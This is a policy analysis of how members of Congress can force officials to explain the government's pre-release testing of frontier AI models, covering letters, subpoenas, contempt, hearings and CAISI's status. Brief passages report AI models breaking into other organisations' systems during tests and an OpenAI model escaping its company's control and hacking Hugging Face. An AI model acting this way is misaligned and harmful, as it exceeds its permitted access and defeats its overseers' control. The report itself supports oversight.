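The best argument for a new panel on model testing is that one staff could follow a model from the developer to CAISI, the NSA and the White House. That would depend on the founding resolution giving the panel both subpoena power and access to the NSA's classified work. If it lacked either, it would get the same partial answers as everyone else. And the House already had a select committee on China when the Intelligence Committee dropped out of the Huang interviews.

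### What a minority can do without the chair

A ranking member who wants to hear from an official has to ask the chair to invite them. Warren did so on June 8, 2026, six days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Senate Banking was about to hold a hearing on AI, and in a letter she urged its chairman, Tim Scott, to hold another with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had reportedly played a leading role in drafting the order, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). At the June 11 hearing, she raised the sale of advanced chips to China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). In late November, Lutnick was dropped from the witness list for the committee's December 3 hearing.

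**Letters.** Any member can write to an official, but the official has no general legal duty to reply. In 2017, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that individual members, including ranking members, have no authority of their own to conduct oversight. In 2019 it encouraged agencies to consider individual members' requests respectfully and answer where they could, but it left the decision to the agencies.

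A House minority has little power to force hearings. On August 10, 2026, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House Democrats, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson urging him to immediately schedule hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Democrats wanted the executives to answer questions under oath and independent experts to testify too. Johnson could ignore the request, and The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* found no sign that he had acted on it.

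Even if Johnson had agreed, Congress would have learned little about the government's tests, because the signatories asked for company leaders and experts but no officials. Greg Casar's office sent OpenAI a more useful letter the same day, with 23 questions and a deadline of August 24. One was whether the models that the White House previews come from the same family as those in the incident. That question is also worth putting to the NSA and CAISI, since they should know which models they received.

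A chair can open an investigation without asking anyone's permission. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, notified OpenAI that his panel was investigating the same incident.

Under House rules, the minority on a committee can call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of the minority members ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Senate has a similar rule for most committees. This right doesn't include subpoena power, so it works best for people who want to testify, such as former CAISI staff or outside testers, and poorly for serving officials whose superiors don't want them to testify. The minority also can't call a hearing itself, so it has to wait for one on the subject.

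Any House member can introduce a **resolution of inquiry**, which asks the President or directs a department head to supply facts. If the committee does not act on it within 14 legislative days, its sponsor can try to force a floor vote. The majority can prevent this by not counting days toward the 14. H. Res. 1131, which GovInfo's *Committees of the House* lists under March 2026, would do this for certain resolutions.

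A 1928 law, now 5 U.S.C. § 2954, is the only one of these tools that puts a duty on the agency. It requires an executive agency to "submit any information requested of it" when any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, ask for something within their committee's jurisdiction. They do not need the chair's consent. Seven House Oversight members could, for example, request the CAISI agreements and the voluntary framework.

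Courts have not settled whether members can sue to enforce the law. In 2017, Democrats on House Oversight asked for records about the government's lease of a Washington building to Trump's hotel business, and sued when they did not get them. In *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that they had standing, meaning that their injury was personal enough for a court to hear the case. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to review the ruling, but vacated it after the members dropped their suit. Members who sue now would have no appeals court ruling to rely on, and would have to distinguish their case from *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court generally denied standing to individual members who claim an injury to Congress as a whole.

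The hotel dispute lasted about six years without a final ruling on whether the agency had to disclose the records. Members asking about a 30-day model review can therefore expect the statute to add weight to a letter, but they can't count on a court to get them the documents in time. Republicans will be in the minority in January, and those on the two committees will be able to use the same law.

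### The August 3 letter, question by question

On August 3, 2026, two days after the deadline for the voluntary framework, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about restrictions that officials had placed in June on models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The signers were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. None of them chairs a committee or sits on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, so they could not use the 1928 law.

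They addressed it to six officials: Marco Rubio (State), Bessent (Treasury), Lutnick (Commerce), the White House chief of staff Susan Wiles, Kratsios, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified response within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary. This format is worth copying because it stops an agency from classifying a whole reply because of one secret paragraph. Warner, a Democrat who signed, was also a plausible reader for any classified annex. His office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) identifies him as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

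The nine questions fall into six types. The replies in the third column are invented to show how an agency could answer accurately but reveal almost nothing. The last column suggests a tighter question for each type.

| Type and question number | What the senators asked | A reply that reveals little | A tighter question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1, 6) | What process and criteria decide whether a model is risky enough to restrict, and when a restriction ends | "The framework is voluntary and restricts nothing." | List every model since January 1, 2026, that an agency asked a developer to delay, limit or change. Attach the written standard for each request. |
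| Legal authority (2, 7) | Which laws allow restrictions, or changes to a model that officials request formally or informally | "We rely on all applicable authorities. The company made the change voluntarily." | For each request on the list, cite the section of law and attach the request. If an official made it orally, give the date and the names of those present. |
| Responsible official (3) | Which agencies and officials evaluate models and make decisions | "Agencies reach decisions through an interagency process." | Name the person who made each decision and every official whose agreement it needed. |
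| Outside experts (4) | Whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and under what authority | "We consult experts as appropriate." | List each outside organisation that has worked on the benchmark, with the date and type of its agreement. |
| Appeal (5) | How a company gets notice, offers evidence and seeks reconsideration | "Companies may raise concerns at any time." | How many companies have objected to a decision? Who reviewed each objection, how long did it take and what changed? |
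| Effect (8, 9) | How officials will avoid disrupting users, and whether restrictions push customers towards Chinese models | "We take these concerns seriously." | Has any agency assessed this in writing? Attach the assessment or state that none exists. |

An official could answer Question 1 accurately by describing the voluntary framework and leaving out the June decisions. The senators asked for the standards that justify restrictions "under the framework laid out under Executive Order 14409", but the order authorises no mandatory restrictions, and the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. Question 2 partly fixes this by mentioning export controls, but it asks which authorities the administration "intends to invoke", so an official could answer it by describing only future plans.

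Questions 8 and 9 are the easiest to evade because they ask for plans and opinions, which an agency can supply without revealing any facts. Question 4 starts with "whether", so the agency can answer yes and add little. Question 3 is harder to evade because the senators listed the bodies whose roles they wanted explained, including CAISI, the NSA and CISA, and a reply that skipped one would be visibly incomplete.

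Question 7 is the best of the nine. It covers changes that officials sought informally, including under threat of an export control, and asks how the administration records them to comply with laws such as the Federal Records Act. A voluntary scheme is likely to produce such informal pressure, because officials who cannot order a change can still call the company and ask for it. The question's weakness is that it asks for the legal authority behind these changes but not for a list of them, so an official who regards every change as the company's own choice has nothing to report.

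The choice of addressees causes another problem. Of the three departments in charge of the framework, only the Treasury received the letter. The senators asked about the NSA's role without writing to its Director, who designates covered models, or to the Secretary of Defense. They also asked six officials in six offices for a single response, which lets each official wait for the others. A better letter would go to every department with a role, assign each question to a named official, and ask any recipient who lacks the information to name the person who has it. This last request would also help when jurisdiction is split.

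The senators asked about access to models but did not ask how many models companies had submitted. A committee that wants to judge voluntary submission needs to ask for that number, separately for the CAISI agreements and the framework. It also needs to ask when the government received and returned each model, and what changes, if any, the developer made because of the tests.

If the officials received the letter on the day it was dated, their 30 days ended on September 2. It is unclear whether any of them replied. If any did, the reply had not led to publication of the standards by September 10, when the White House still had not released the framework. Senators do not have to publish the answers they receive, so a new chair's staff should begin by asking the five senators' offices what replies they received.

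### The Cantwell and Rounds letter

Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, took a different approach on October 13, 2026. They wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's new AI task force. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted a national response built on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI". Two of their priorities concern the testing agencies directly:

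- NIST and CAISI (CAISSI in their letter, under its new name) should develop safety and security standards faster, with enough money and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models.
- CAISI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories should be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, with qualified outside testers adding to their work.

The two senators urged the administration to act, whereas the five Democrats in August had mainly asked it to explain itself. Officials can agree with a request for adequate funding without disclosing how much money CAISI has or how many people it employs. But the October letter has three advantages over the August one. It is bipartisan, so the White House cannot dismiss it as an opposition attack. It went to Clayton, whose task force was already working on recommendations for the President. And its two signers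 cover both halves of the testing system, because Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees CAISI and Rounds chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

Republicans had already brought up what testing should cover. Three days after Trump signed the June order, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana praised it in a letter to the administration but asked agencies to consider, in any voluntary testing, the risk that AI could improve itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). The order's definition of a covered model does not include that risk.

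No reply to Cantwell and Rounds is publicly known. Rounds will lose his subcommittee chairmanship in January. If Cantwell takes over the Commerce Committee as planned, she will be able to raise the same points with Kratsios at a hearing by asking about budgets, staff and completed tests.

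## Making an official testify

The five senators who wrote to six officials in August could not make any of them answer. A committee has more options. Its staff usually invite the official first, negotiate if he hesitates, and turn to a subpoena, contempt or a lawsuit only if that fails. An invitation can produce a witness within weeks, but the two best-known lawsuits over White House witnesses each took about two years. An inquiry into a 30-day model review will therefore depend mostly on invitations and negotiation.

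### Invitation and negotiation

A chair invites a witness by letter, usually after committee staff have talked to the agency. The chair doesn't need a vote or a legal argument to do this, and a willing witness tends to arrive prepared. Both chambers generally require a week's public notice of a hearing, and cabinet members often want more. The Congressional Research Service considers voluntary help like this the main part of congressional investigations.

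If the agency resists, the two sides bargain over the date, topics and format, a process lawyers call accommodation. In *United States v. AT&T* (1977), a federal appeals court described an "implicit constitutional mandate" for both branches to look for a compromise. Bargaining often works, but it has no time limit. An agency can offer a private briefing instead of a hearing, a deputy instead of the director, or a date after the model is already on sale. A committee can limit this by stating in its first letter a deadline and what it will do if the agency misses it.

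That letter should also tell the agency to preserve its records. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told House members on December 1, 2026, that he had regularly deleted messages, including some with President Trump, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He promised to keep his messages from then on.

### Transcribed interviews and depositions

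Huang made that admission in a transcribed interview, which is recorded questioning in private, usually by agreement. He answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours, with the leaders of two House committees and a lawyer for each in the room. His public Senate hearing two days later lasted a little over three hours. The extra time lets a questioner follow up on vague answers, and the privacy lets a witness discuss company secrets.

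The public learns nothing from a private interview until the committee releases a transcript, and the witness may still fail to remember. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, said the phrases he heard most from Huang were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Hendrix and Jackson record that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the interview should not replace a public hearing. For model testing, an interview suits CAISI's evaluators better than the Commerce Secretary, because the evaluators know how long a test ran and what they left out.

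A deposition is formal testimony taken under oath, and a committee can compel it. The House gave this power to every standing committee except Rules for 2025 and 2026, and the new House will have to decide in January whether to renew it. The Congressional Research Service lists only a few Senate committees that appear to have it. The list includes Commerce, which oversees CAISI, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, but not Banking or Armed Services.

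Lying to a committee's investigators is a crime even without an oath, punishable by up to five years in prison. A witness who lies under oath to staff can also be charged with perjury, but only if the committee has formally authorised staff to take sworn testimony.

House rules bar an agency's lawyers from depositions of its employees. The Justice Department argues that a committee cannot compel officials to testify about possibly privileged matters without agency counsel, and the House dropped two lawsuits that depended on this question before any court decided it. A chair who wants to hear from a CAISI scientist soon may do better to offer a transcribed interview with the agency's lawyer present, though the scientist may speak less freely.

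### Subpoenas

In the House, most committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone after notifying or consulting the ranking member. Senate chairs need the ranking member's consent or a committee vote, except the chairs of Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and of its investigations subcommittee, who need neither. From January, a House chair could subpoena a CAISI official in a day. If Maria Cantwell chairs Senate Commerce, she would have to persuade the senior Republican or call a vote, which her party should win.

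The Supreme Court explained in *McGrain v. Daugherty* that committees need subpoena power because "mere requests for such information often are unavailing". A recipient who objects to a subpoena generally cannot sue to cancel it, and must instead refuse to comply and raise the objections when Congress tries to enforce it.

Witnesses rarely succeed in arguing that an inquiry into a government programme serves no legislative purpose, but a committee can still lose by being vague. In *Watkins v. United States*, the Supreme Court overturned the contempt conviction of a labour organiser who had refused to tell a House subcommittee which former associates had been Communists, because the subcommittee had not made clear to him what it was investigating or how the questions related to it. A chair who asks about model testing should therefore announce at the start that the committee is considering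 legislation on early access to models, and be ready to explain how each disputed question relates to that subject.

*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) set a stricter test for a president's personal papers. House committees had subpoenaed Trump's financial records from his accounting firm and banks, and he sued to stop the companies from complying. The Court told judges to consider four things:

1. Whether Congress could get the information elsewhere.
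2. Whether the subpoena is broader than the legislative aim requires.
3. How good the evidence of that aim is.
4. How heavily the subpoena would burden the President.

The Congressional Research Service interprets this test as applying only to presidential records. A subpoena for records of Trump's personal investments in AI companies would have to meet it, but a subpoena to the Commerce Department for CAISI's test reports should not have to.

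Companies' confidential information is a more likely obstacle. Officials sometimes cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The Congressional Research Service finds no sign in the law's history that Congress meant it to apply to disclosures to Congress. If a company is willing to give the committee its CAISI agreement but worries about the confidentiality terms, the committee can send a "friendly subpoena", which gives the company legal cover to cooperate.

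### What an official can withhold

An official who obeys a subpoena may still refuse to answer particular questions by citing executive privilege. *Congressional Requests for Confidential Executive Branch Information*, a 1989 Justice Department opinion, takes the position that no formal claim of privilege is needed before a subpoena arrives, so an agency can decline a letter on grounds of "confidentiality" without anyone asking the President. Once a subpoena arrives, the administration must decide whether keeping the information secret justifies a formal claim of privilege.

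Executive privilege covers several claims of different strength, and records about model testing could fall under at least three:

- **State secrets.** Courts defer most to claims about military and diplomatic secrets. The NSA's classified benchmark is the obvious candidate, although members of the Intelligence committees can ask to discuss it in a closed session.
- **Presidential communications.** This protects confidential advice on the President's own decisions, such as a memo on whether Trump should sign Executive Order 14409. Congress can overcome it by showing that the material is "demonstrably critical" to its work.
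- **Deliberative process.** This protects an agency's internal debate before it reaches a decision. It does not cover plain facts, and the agency has to separate those out and hand them over.

The third claim would protect less than officials may suggest. It could cover an evaluator's memo arguing for a delay, which is deliberative, but it should not cover the model's test scores, which are facts. It also should not cover the finished text of the voluntary framework, which is no longer a draft. Because Trump assigned the NSA's Director to designate covered models, the administration would struggle to present a designation as the President's own decision.

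A committee also has to show why it needs the material. In 1974 an appeals court refused to enforce a Senate committee's subpoena for President Nixon's tapes, partly because the House already had many of them and Nixon had published transcripts. If CAISI has already given a committee a summary of a test, the chair should be able to name a decision about legislation that requires more than the summary.

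### Contempt

Congress made defying its subpoenas a crime in 1857, and the penalty now includes up to a year in jail. The committee reports the refusal to the full chamber, which ordinarily votes on it, and the presiding officer then sends the case to a federal prosecutor. By law, the prosecutor has a "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department, which employs the prosecutor, maintains that it may decide otherwise.

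The criminal contempt law is weakest against serving officials. If the President told the NSA's Director to refuse a subpoena, a prosecutor who answers to the same President would have to charge him. The Congressional Research Service concludes that no credible threat of prosecution currently exists in such a case. Steve Bannon's case went differently because the White House had changed hands. He defied a subpoena from the House committee investigating the January 6, 2021, attack, relying on former President Trump's claim of privilege, which President Biden did not support. A grand jury indicted him in November 2021, about seven weeks after the subpoena.

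A contempt vote can work without a prosecution. In 1982 the House cited Anne Gorsuch, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, for withholding documents from a subcommittee. She was the first cabinet-level official it had cited, according to a guide to House practice published by the Government Publishing Office. The Justice Department sued the House instead of prosecuting her, but a judge dismissed the suit. Within about three months of the vote, the administration agreed to let members see the documents. In 1996 the White House handed over disputed documents about its travel office on the day the House was due to vote on contempt.

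Each chamber can also arrest a defiant witness itself. In *McGrain*, the Senate's deputy sergeant-at-arms took the reluctant witness into custody in Ohio. Neither chamber seems to have used this power since the 1930s. Garvey (2019), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, lists reviving it among several possible reforms. Another would automatically cut an agency's funding once a chamber approves a contempt citation. He warns that some of these reforms raise constitutional concerns.

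### Going to court

A committee that cares more about getting testimony than punishing an official can ask a federal judge to order the official to testify. An official who disobeys the order risks contempt of court, which judges can enforce themselves. This process is slow, as two House cases about White House lawyers show.

In 2007 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Harriet Miers, President Bush's former White House counsel, to testify about the firing of federal prosecutors. The administration said she did not have to appear at all. In July 2008, more than a year after the subpoena, a district judge ruled that she did. The administration appealed, and the parties settled in March 2009, after Bush had left office.

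The same committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former counsel, on April 22, 2019. It won in the district court but lost before a panel of three appeals judges. The full appeals court then held that the committee had standing to sue, but the same panel ruled against it again, holding that no law gave the House a basis for this kind of suit. The full court agreed to review that ruling, but the parties settled in May 2021, and McGahn gave a transcribed interview behind closed doors. The court then vacated the panel's last ruling and left in place its own decision that committees have standing to bring such cases.

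Federal courts in Washington are now more likely to hear a House lawsuit to enforce a subpoena, but the process is no faster. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so a committee that started a case like McGahn's in January 2027 could run out of time before hearing any testimony.

A statute lets the Senate sue people who refuse to testify, but it excludes officials who refuse on behalf of the executive branch. A judge has suggested that senators could sue such officials under other laws. The Senate has not tried this since it passed the statute in the late 1970s.

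### Which AI officials can refuse to come

The Miers and McGahn disputes involved a broader claim than privilege. A cabinet secretary who claims privilege still has to appear and decline individual questions, but the Justice Department maintains that the President's closest advisers do not have to appear at all. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Testimonial Immunity Before Congress of the Former Counsel to the President* (2019) states that the department had held this view for nearly five decades, and it extends the view to advisers who have left.

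The judges in both cases rejected the claim. In McGahn's case, Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, who now sits on the Supreme Court, criticised the department for relying only on its own opinions, according to Point of Order's *How Should the January 6 Committee Respond to Trump’s Lawsuit?*. Congress has not accepted the claim either. A second Justice Department opinion from 2019 quotes Elijah Cummings, then chairman of House Oversight, calling it "baseless". But no appeals court has settled the question, so an adviser can still rely on the department's view while a committee spends two years in court.

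Senate confirmation is a rough guide to who can claim immunity from testifying to Congress. Confirmed officials usually run bodies that Congress created and funds, and they testify routinely. But the Justice Department bases immunity on how closely a person advises the President, and some people both run such a body and advise the President.

| Official | Route to the post | Likely argument against testifying |
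|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios, director of OSTP | Senate confirmed him in 2025 | Immunity for his second role as the President's science adviser |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Senate confirmed him in 2025 | Privilege over particular conversations with the President |
| David Sacks, AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 | Trump appointed him without a Senate vote | Immunity for his official duties, even after leaving |
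| Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence and chair of the AI task force | Senate confirmed him in 2026 | Classification, and privilege over the task force's advice |
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Trump appointed her without a Senate vote | Complete immunity from compelled testimony |

Kratsios is the hardest to classify because he is both director of OSTP and the President's science adviser. He has already testified in both chambers, but Executive Order 14409 names the science adviser, not the OSTP director, as someone the NSA consults on covered models. He could agree to discuss OSTP's work but decline to discuss designations. A committee should ask about both roles in its invitation so that it learns of any such limit during negotiations rather than at the hearing.

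Sacks served as a special government employee, a part-time status limited to 130 working days a year, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He became co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers in March, so he had already left the White House job in May, when he reportedly pushed back against the June order. Immunity for a former adviser's official duties would therefore be a poor reason to avoid questions about that pushback. The administration could still claim privilege over anything he told Trump directly.

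Clayton's position gives Congress the most leverage over him. He had a confirmation hearing before the Senate Intelligence Committee on July 15, 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and federal law requires him to keep both Intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. That duty probably does not cover the AI task force, which also deals with consumers and religious groups. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Congress would find those two hardest to question, so a committee that wants the task force's findings should ask Clayton for them.

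Where officials work can also affect how easily Congress gets information from them. CAISI's director is an ordinary Commerce Department official with no plausible claim to immunity from testifying. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes staff reporting informally to a White House office. That would not make them close presidential advisers, but the administration could more easily argue that their memos are advice to the President.

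### The demand to Howard Lutnick

The Senate Banking Committee went through several of these steps with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in late 2026, over how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China despite export controls. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had called for him to testify on December 11, 2025 (Alper, 2025), but she could not compel him. Almost a year later, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked him to testify, and Lutnick agreed to appear voluntarily on December 10, 2026.

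On December 1, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters that Lutnick had pulled out of the hearing and said he would vote for a subpoena. According to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026), Scott then told the Commerce Department in a public post to keep all records about Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. In the same post, he called Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, to testify and said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to do so. Within hours, the White House said Lutnick would accept a new date and denied having told him to stay away.

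The next plan was for Lutnick to give a sworn interview in private on December 17, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*. On the evening of December 2, he announced on social media that he would come to a public hearing on December 17 instead.

On December 3, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, moved to subpoena Lutnick if he did not appear, and the committee agreed by voice vote, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. Nobody called out a no. A voice vote does not record who supported the motion, which may have helped Republicans who did not want to be on record defying Trump. The motion authorises Scott to issue the subpoena later, as the Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony* explains. The next day, Trump called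 the vote "insulting" and said he didn't know why the senators "had to issue a subpoena", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says It's 'Insulting' Lutnick Was Sent Subpoena* (2026), although they had not yet issued one.

If Lutnick does not appear on December 17, Scott will have 17 days left as chairman. The Justice Department would probably not prosecute, and the Senate's statute would not help against an official who refuses on the administration's behalf. But Warren could take up the matter in January. The Court held in *McGrain* that the Senate is a continuing body, so its inquiries do not have to end when a Congress does.

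Some of this would apply to an inquiry into model testing. Lutnick is also responsible for CAISI, and a chair could demand records, call a deputy and threaten compulsion on the same day, as Scott did. If the committee called both CAISI's director and the Secretary, it would still have a witness if one of them withdrew. On December 17, senators could properly ask Lutnick about the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, because his department imposed them under export controls. Questions about CAISI's voluntary tests fit the hearing's subject less well and belong mainly to Senate Commerce.

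Two of Scott's advantages would not carry over to model testing. First, his own party was angry after weeks of news about Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Testing has produced nothing comparable. Second, the law gives Congress more access to information about export controls. According to Rep. Gregory Meeks's office, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give the chair or ranking member of the appropriate committee information it obtains in administering the controls. No such law covers what CAISI learns from a company that volunteers a model.

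### Leverage outside court

Officials often give way because they want something else from Congress. The annual spending bills are the broadest source of pressure, since members can cut an office's money or attach conditions to it. In the defence authorisation for fiscal year 2026, which Trump was keen to sign, Congress withheld a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until he gave the Armed Services committees unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Members could write a similar condition for the voluntary framework, naming the document they want and the office whose money would be withheld. Trump could veto the condition only by vetoing the whole bill.

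The Senate can also bargain over confirmations. Because the Senate has 56 Democrats, a nominee will need at least six of their votes even if every Republican and the Vice President are in favour. Committees can ask nominees to promise to testify and hand over records, and senators can cite a public promise later. In December 2025, senators quoted Lutnick's confirmation testimony in favour of tougher export controls back to him in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. But this leverage largely ends with the vote, and Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton already have their jobs. CAISI's director does not need confirmation.

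These methods are quick only when a deadline is near. A condition in a spending bill drafted in spring may not take effect until autumn or later, by which time a company will have released several new models.

### How British committees get ministers to appear

In Britain, House of Commons select committees question ministers regularly and almost never use formal compulsion. They can send for "persons, papers and records", but they cannot order members of either House of Parliament to attend, and nearly all ministers are members. Ministers come by convention and because they have to face the same MPs in the chamber. Civil servants speak on their minister's behalf under government guidance called the Osmotherly Rules. The minister decides who goes, but usually agrees when a committee asks for a named official.

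The system works less well on people outside Parliament. In 2018, Dominic Cummings, who had run the main campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, refused to appear before a committee investigating disinformation. The Commons found him in contempt the next year and admonished him, but imposed no other penalty. A few months later he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

Model testing in Britain was also voluntary, and in May 2024 the Commons science committee reported its concern that the country's AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the company's reasons, but it had no power to order the government to do so.

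## Questioning officials at a hearing

Each questioner at a hearing gets little time with the official. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, was the only witness at a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on the administration's AI Action Plan on September 10, 2025. Fourteen senators questioned him, and the hearing lasted an hour and 43 minutes, including opening speeches, according to the printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). On January 14, 2026, 22 House members questioned him about the same plan before a Science subcommittee, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). No member got a second turn at either hearing, and none asked how many models CAISI had tested.

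### How a hearing works for the questioner

Witnesses normally send the committee a written statement in advance and summarise it aloud. The official chooses what goes into it, so it mainly covers what the administration wants to talk about. Kratsios's spoken statement to the senators followed his written one almost word for word, and he did not mention CAISI or model testing in either. He also left both out of his opening statement to the House. A chair who wants the written statement to cover testing should use the invitation to list the points it should address.

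Members then question the witness in turn. In the House, each member normally has five minutes, which includes the witness's answers. Long answers therefore leave less time for questions, though some members don't mind. Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, gave Kratsios the rest of his time to describe his "vision", and Kratsios talked about the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI.

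House rules let a committee vote to allow some members to question a witness for longer than the usual five minutes, or to allow its staff to ask questions. Each option allows up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. The extra time suits technical subjects. A staff lawyer with half an hour could take a CAISI official through a single evaluation, from the day the model arrived to the day the developer got the results, which no member could do in five minutes.

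Members who get no extra time have to rely on one another to ask follow-up questions. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan asked Kratsios why agencies had bought Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it had produced antisemitic content. Jacky Rosen of Nevada returned to the subject two turns later. Members who want to follow up for one another on model testing should agree on the order of their questions beforehand.

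An oath changes less than it may seem to, because lying to Congress is a crime with or without one, and an official who stays vague isn't lying. Kratsios does not appear to have taken an oath at either hearing, whereas the witnesses at a House Homeland Security hearing in June 2026 had to swear to tell the truth.

After a hearing, members can send the official written questions for the record. Senators had a week to send theirs to Kratsios, who then had two weeks to answer. In the House, the record stayed open for ten days. The official can answer at any length and has time to look things up, so "I'm not familiar with that" is no longer a good excuse. But members can't interrupt, and the answers may be published months later.

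A committee can also vote to close a hearing if open testimony would endanger national security. The news site CyberScoop reported that the House Homeland Security panel had held a series of closed-door meetings on AI and cybersecurity before its public hearing in June. In a closed session, members could ask the NSA where it had set the threshold for a covered frontier model and which models had crossed it. The answers would help them judge the scheme, but they could not repeat the classified parts in public debate. An official may also offer a closed session to avoid an awkward question. The member can then ask which part of the answer is classified and request the rest immediately.

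### Whether the government can test models well

In September 2025, Senator John Hickenlooper asked Kratsios how advanced the field of AI evaluation was. "I think it is certainly not advanced enough," Kratsios replied. He said his top priority for NIST would be the science of measuring models, because people were arguing about what to test before anyone had worked out how to test it.

CAISI had been working under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for a year, and the President's science adviser was conceding that the methods for such work were incomplete. If he was right, the government could receive every frontier model before release and still miss a danger. But Hickenlooper moved on to apprenticeships, so the committee did not learn which tests Kratsios thought were weak or how much weight officials gave to their results. The methods may have improved in the 15 months since, which is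 a good reason to ask again.

Kratsios went further in January, when Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, asked whether standard evaluation documents, which she compared to nutrition labels, would be useful. He said they were worth looking at, and that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He expected most businesses to use smaller models adapted to fields such as finance or health, and thought NIST would do more good by working out how to measure those.

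He may have been talking only about NIST's work on standards. Still, CAISI's agreements cover exactly that small handful, and less than five months later Trump set up an early-access scheme for the most capable models. McBride used her remaining seconds to ask for help with her bill. Nobody asked Kratsios whether he wanted CAISI to test fewer frontier models, or whether he had told anyone there. The answers matter more now that he reportedly helps manage CAISI.

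Members also learned little about tests for particular dangers. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked how Kratsios saw the risk of AI systems that improve themselves, and said it was probably irresponsible not to have a plan. Kratsios favoured funding research and warned against regulating "hypothetical harms". Whitesides did not ask whether any agency tested models for this ability. In September, Kratsios told Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware that several agencies could already test language models for some biosecurity risks. She did not ask which ones, and though she said she would submit more questions in writing, the printed record contains none from her.

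### CAISI's legal status and its resources

CAISI has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or close it. Members asked Kratsios three times in about four months whether he supported writing it into law.

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, went first and asked Kratsios to commit to working with him on a bill to authorise the centre. Kratsios said yes, which committed him to discussing the bill but not to supporting it. Maria Cantwell then asked in writing whether he would support codifying CAISI so that it could develop voluntary standards and facilities for testing frontier models for national security. In his reply, he mentioned testing facilities for agriculture, transportation and healthcare and promised to work with her on legislation about NIST, but he did not mention CAISI.

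In January, Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House hearing, made a better case. He argued that it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency for work that needs continuity, and asked whether Congress should codify CAISI. Kratsios did not answer yes or no, but he called the centre "a very important part" of the AI agenda, praised its shift in emphasis from safety to standards, and said it should concentrate on what NIST does well.

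White House officials often can't endorse a bill until the administration has taken a formal position on it. A member who suspects an official is holding back for this reason can ask whether the administration has a position and, if not, who is preparing one.

Obernolte got a clearer answer on July 22, 2026, at a full committee hearing on research priorities, where Kratsios was again the only witness, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Obernolte asked whether CAISI had enough resources. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," Kratsios said, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). He explained that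 testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

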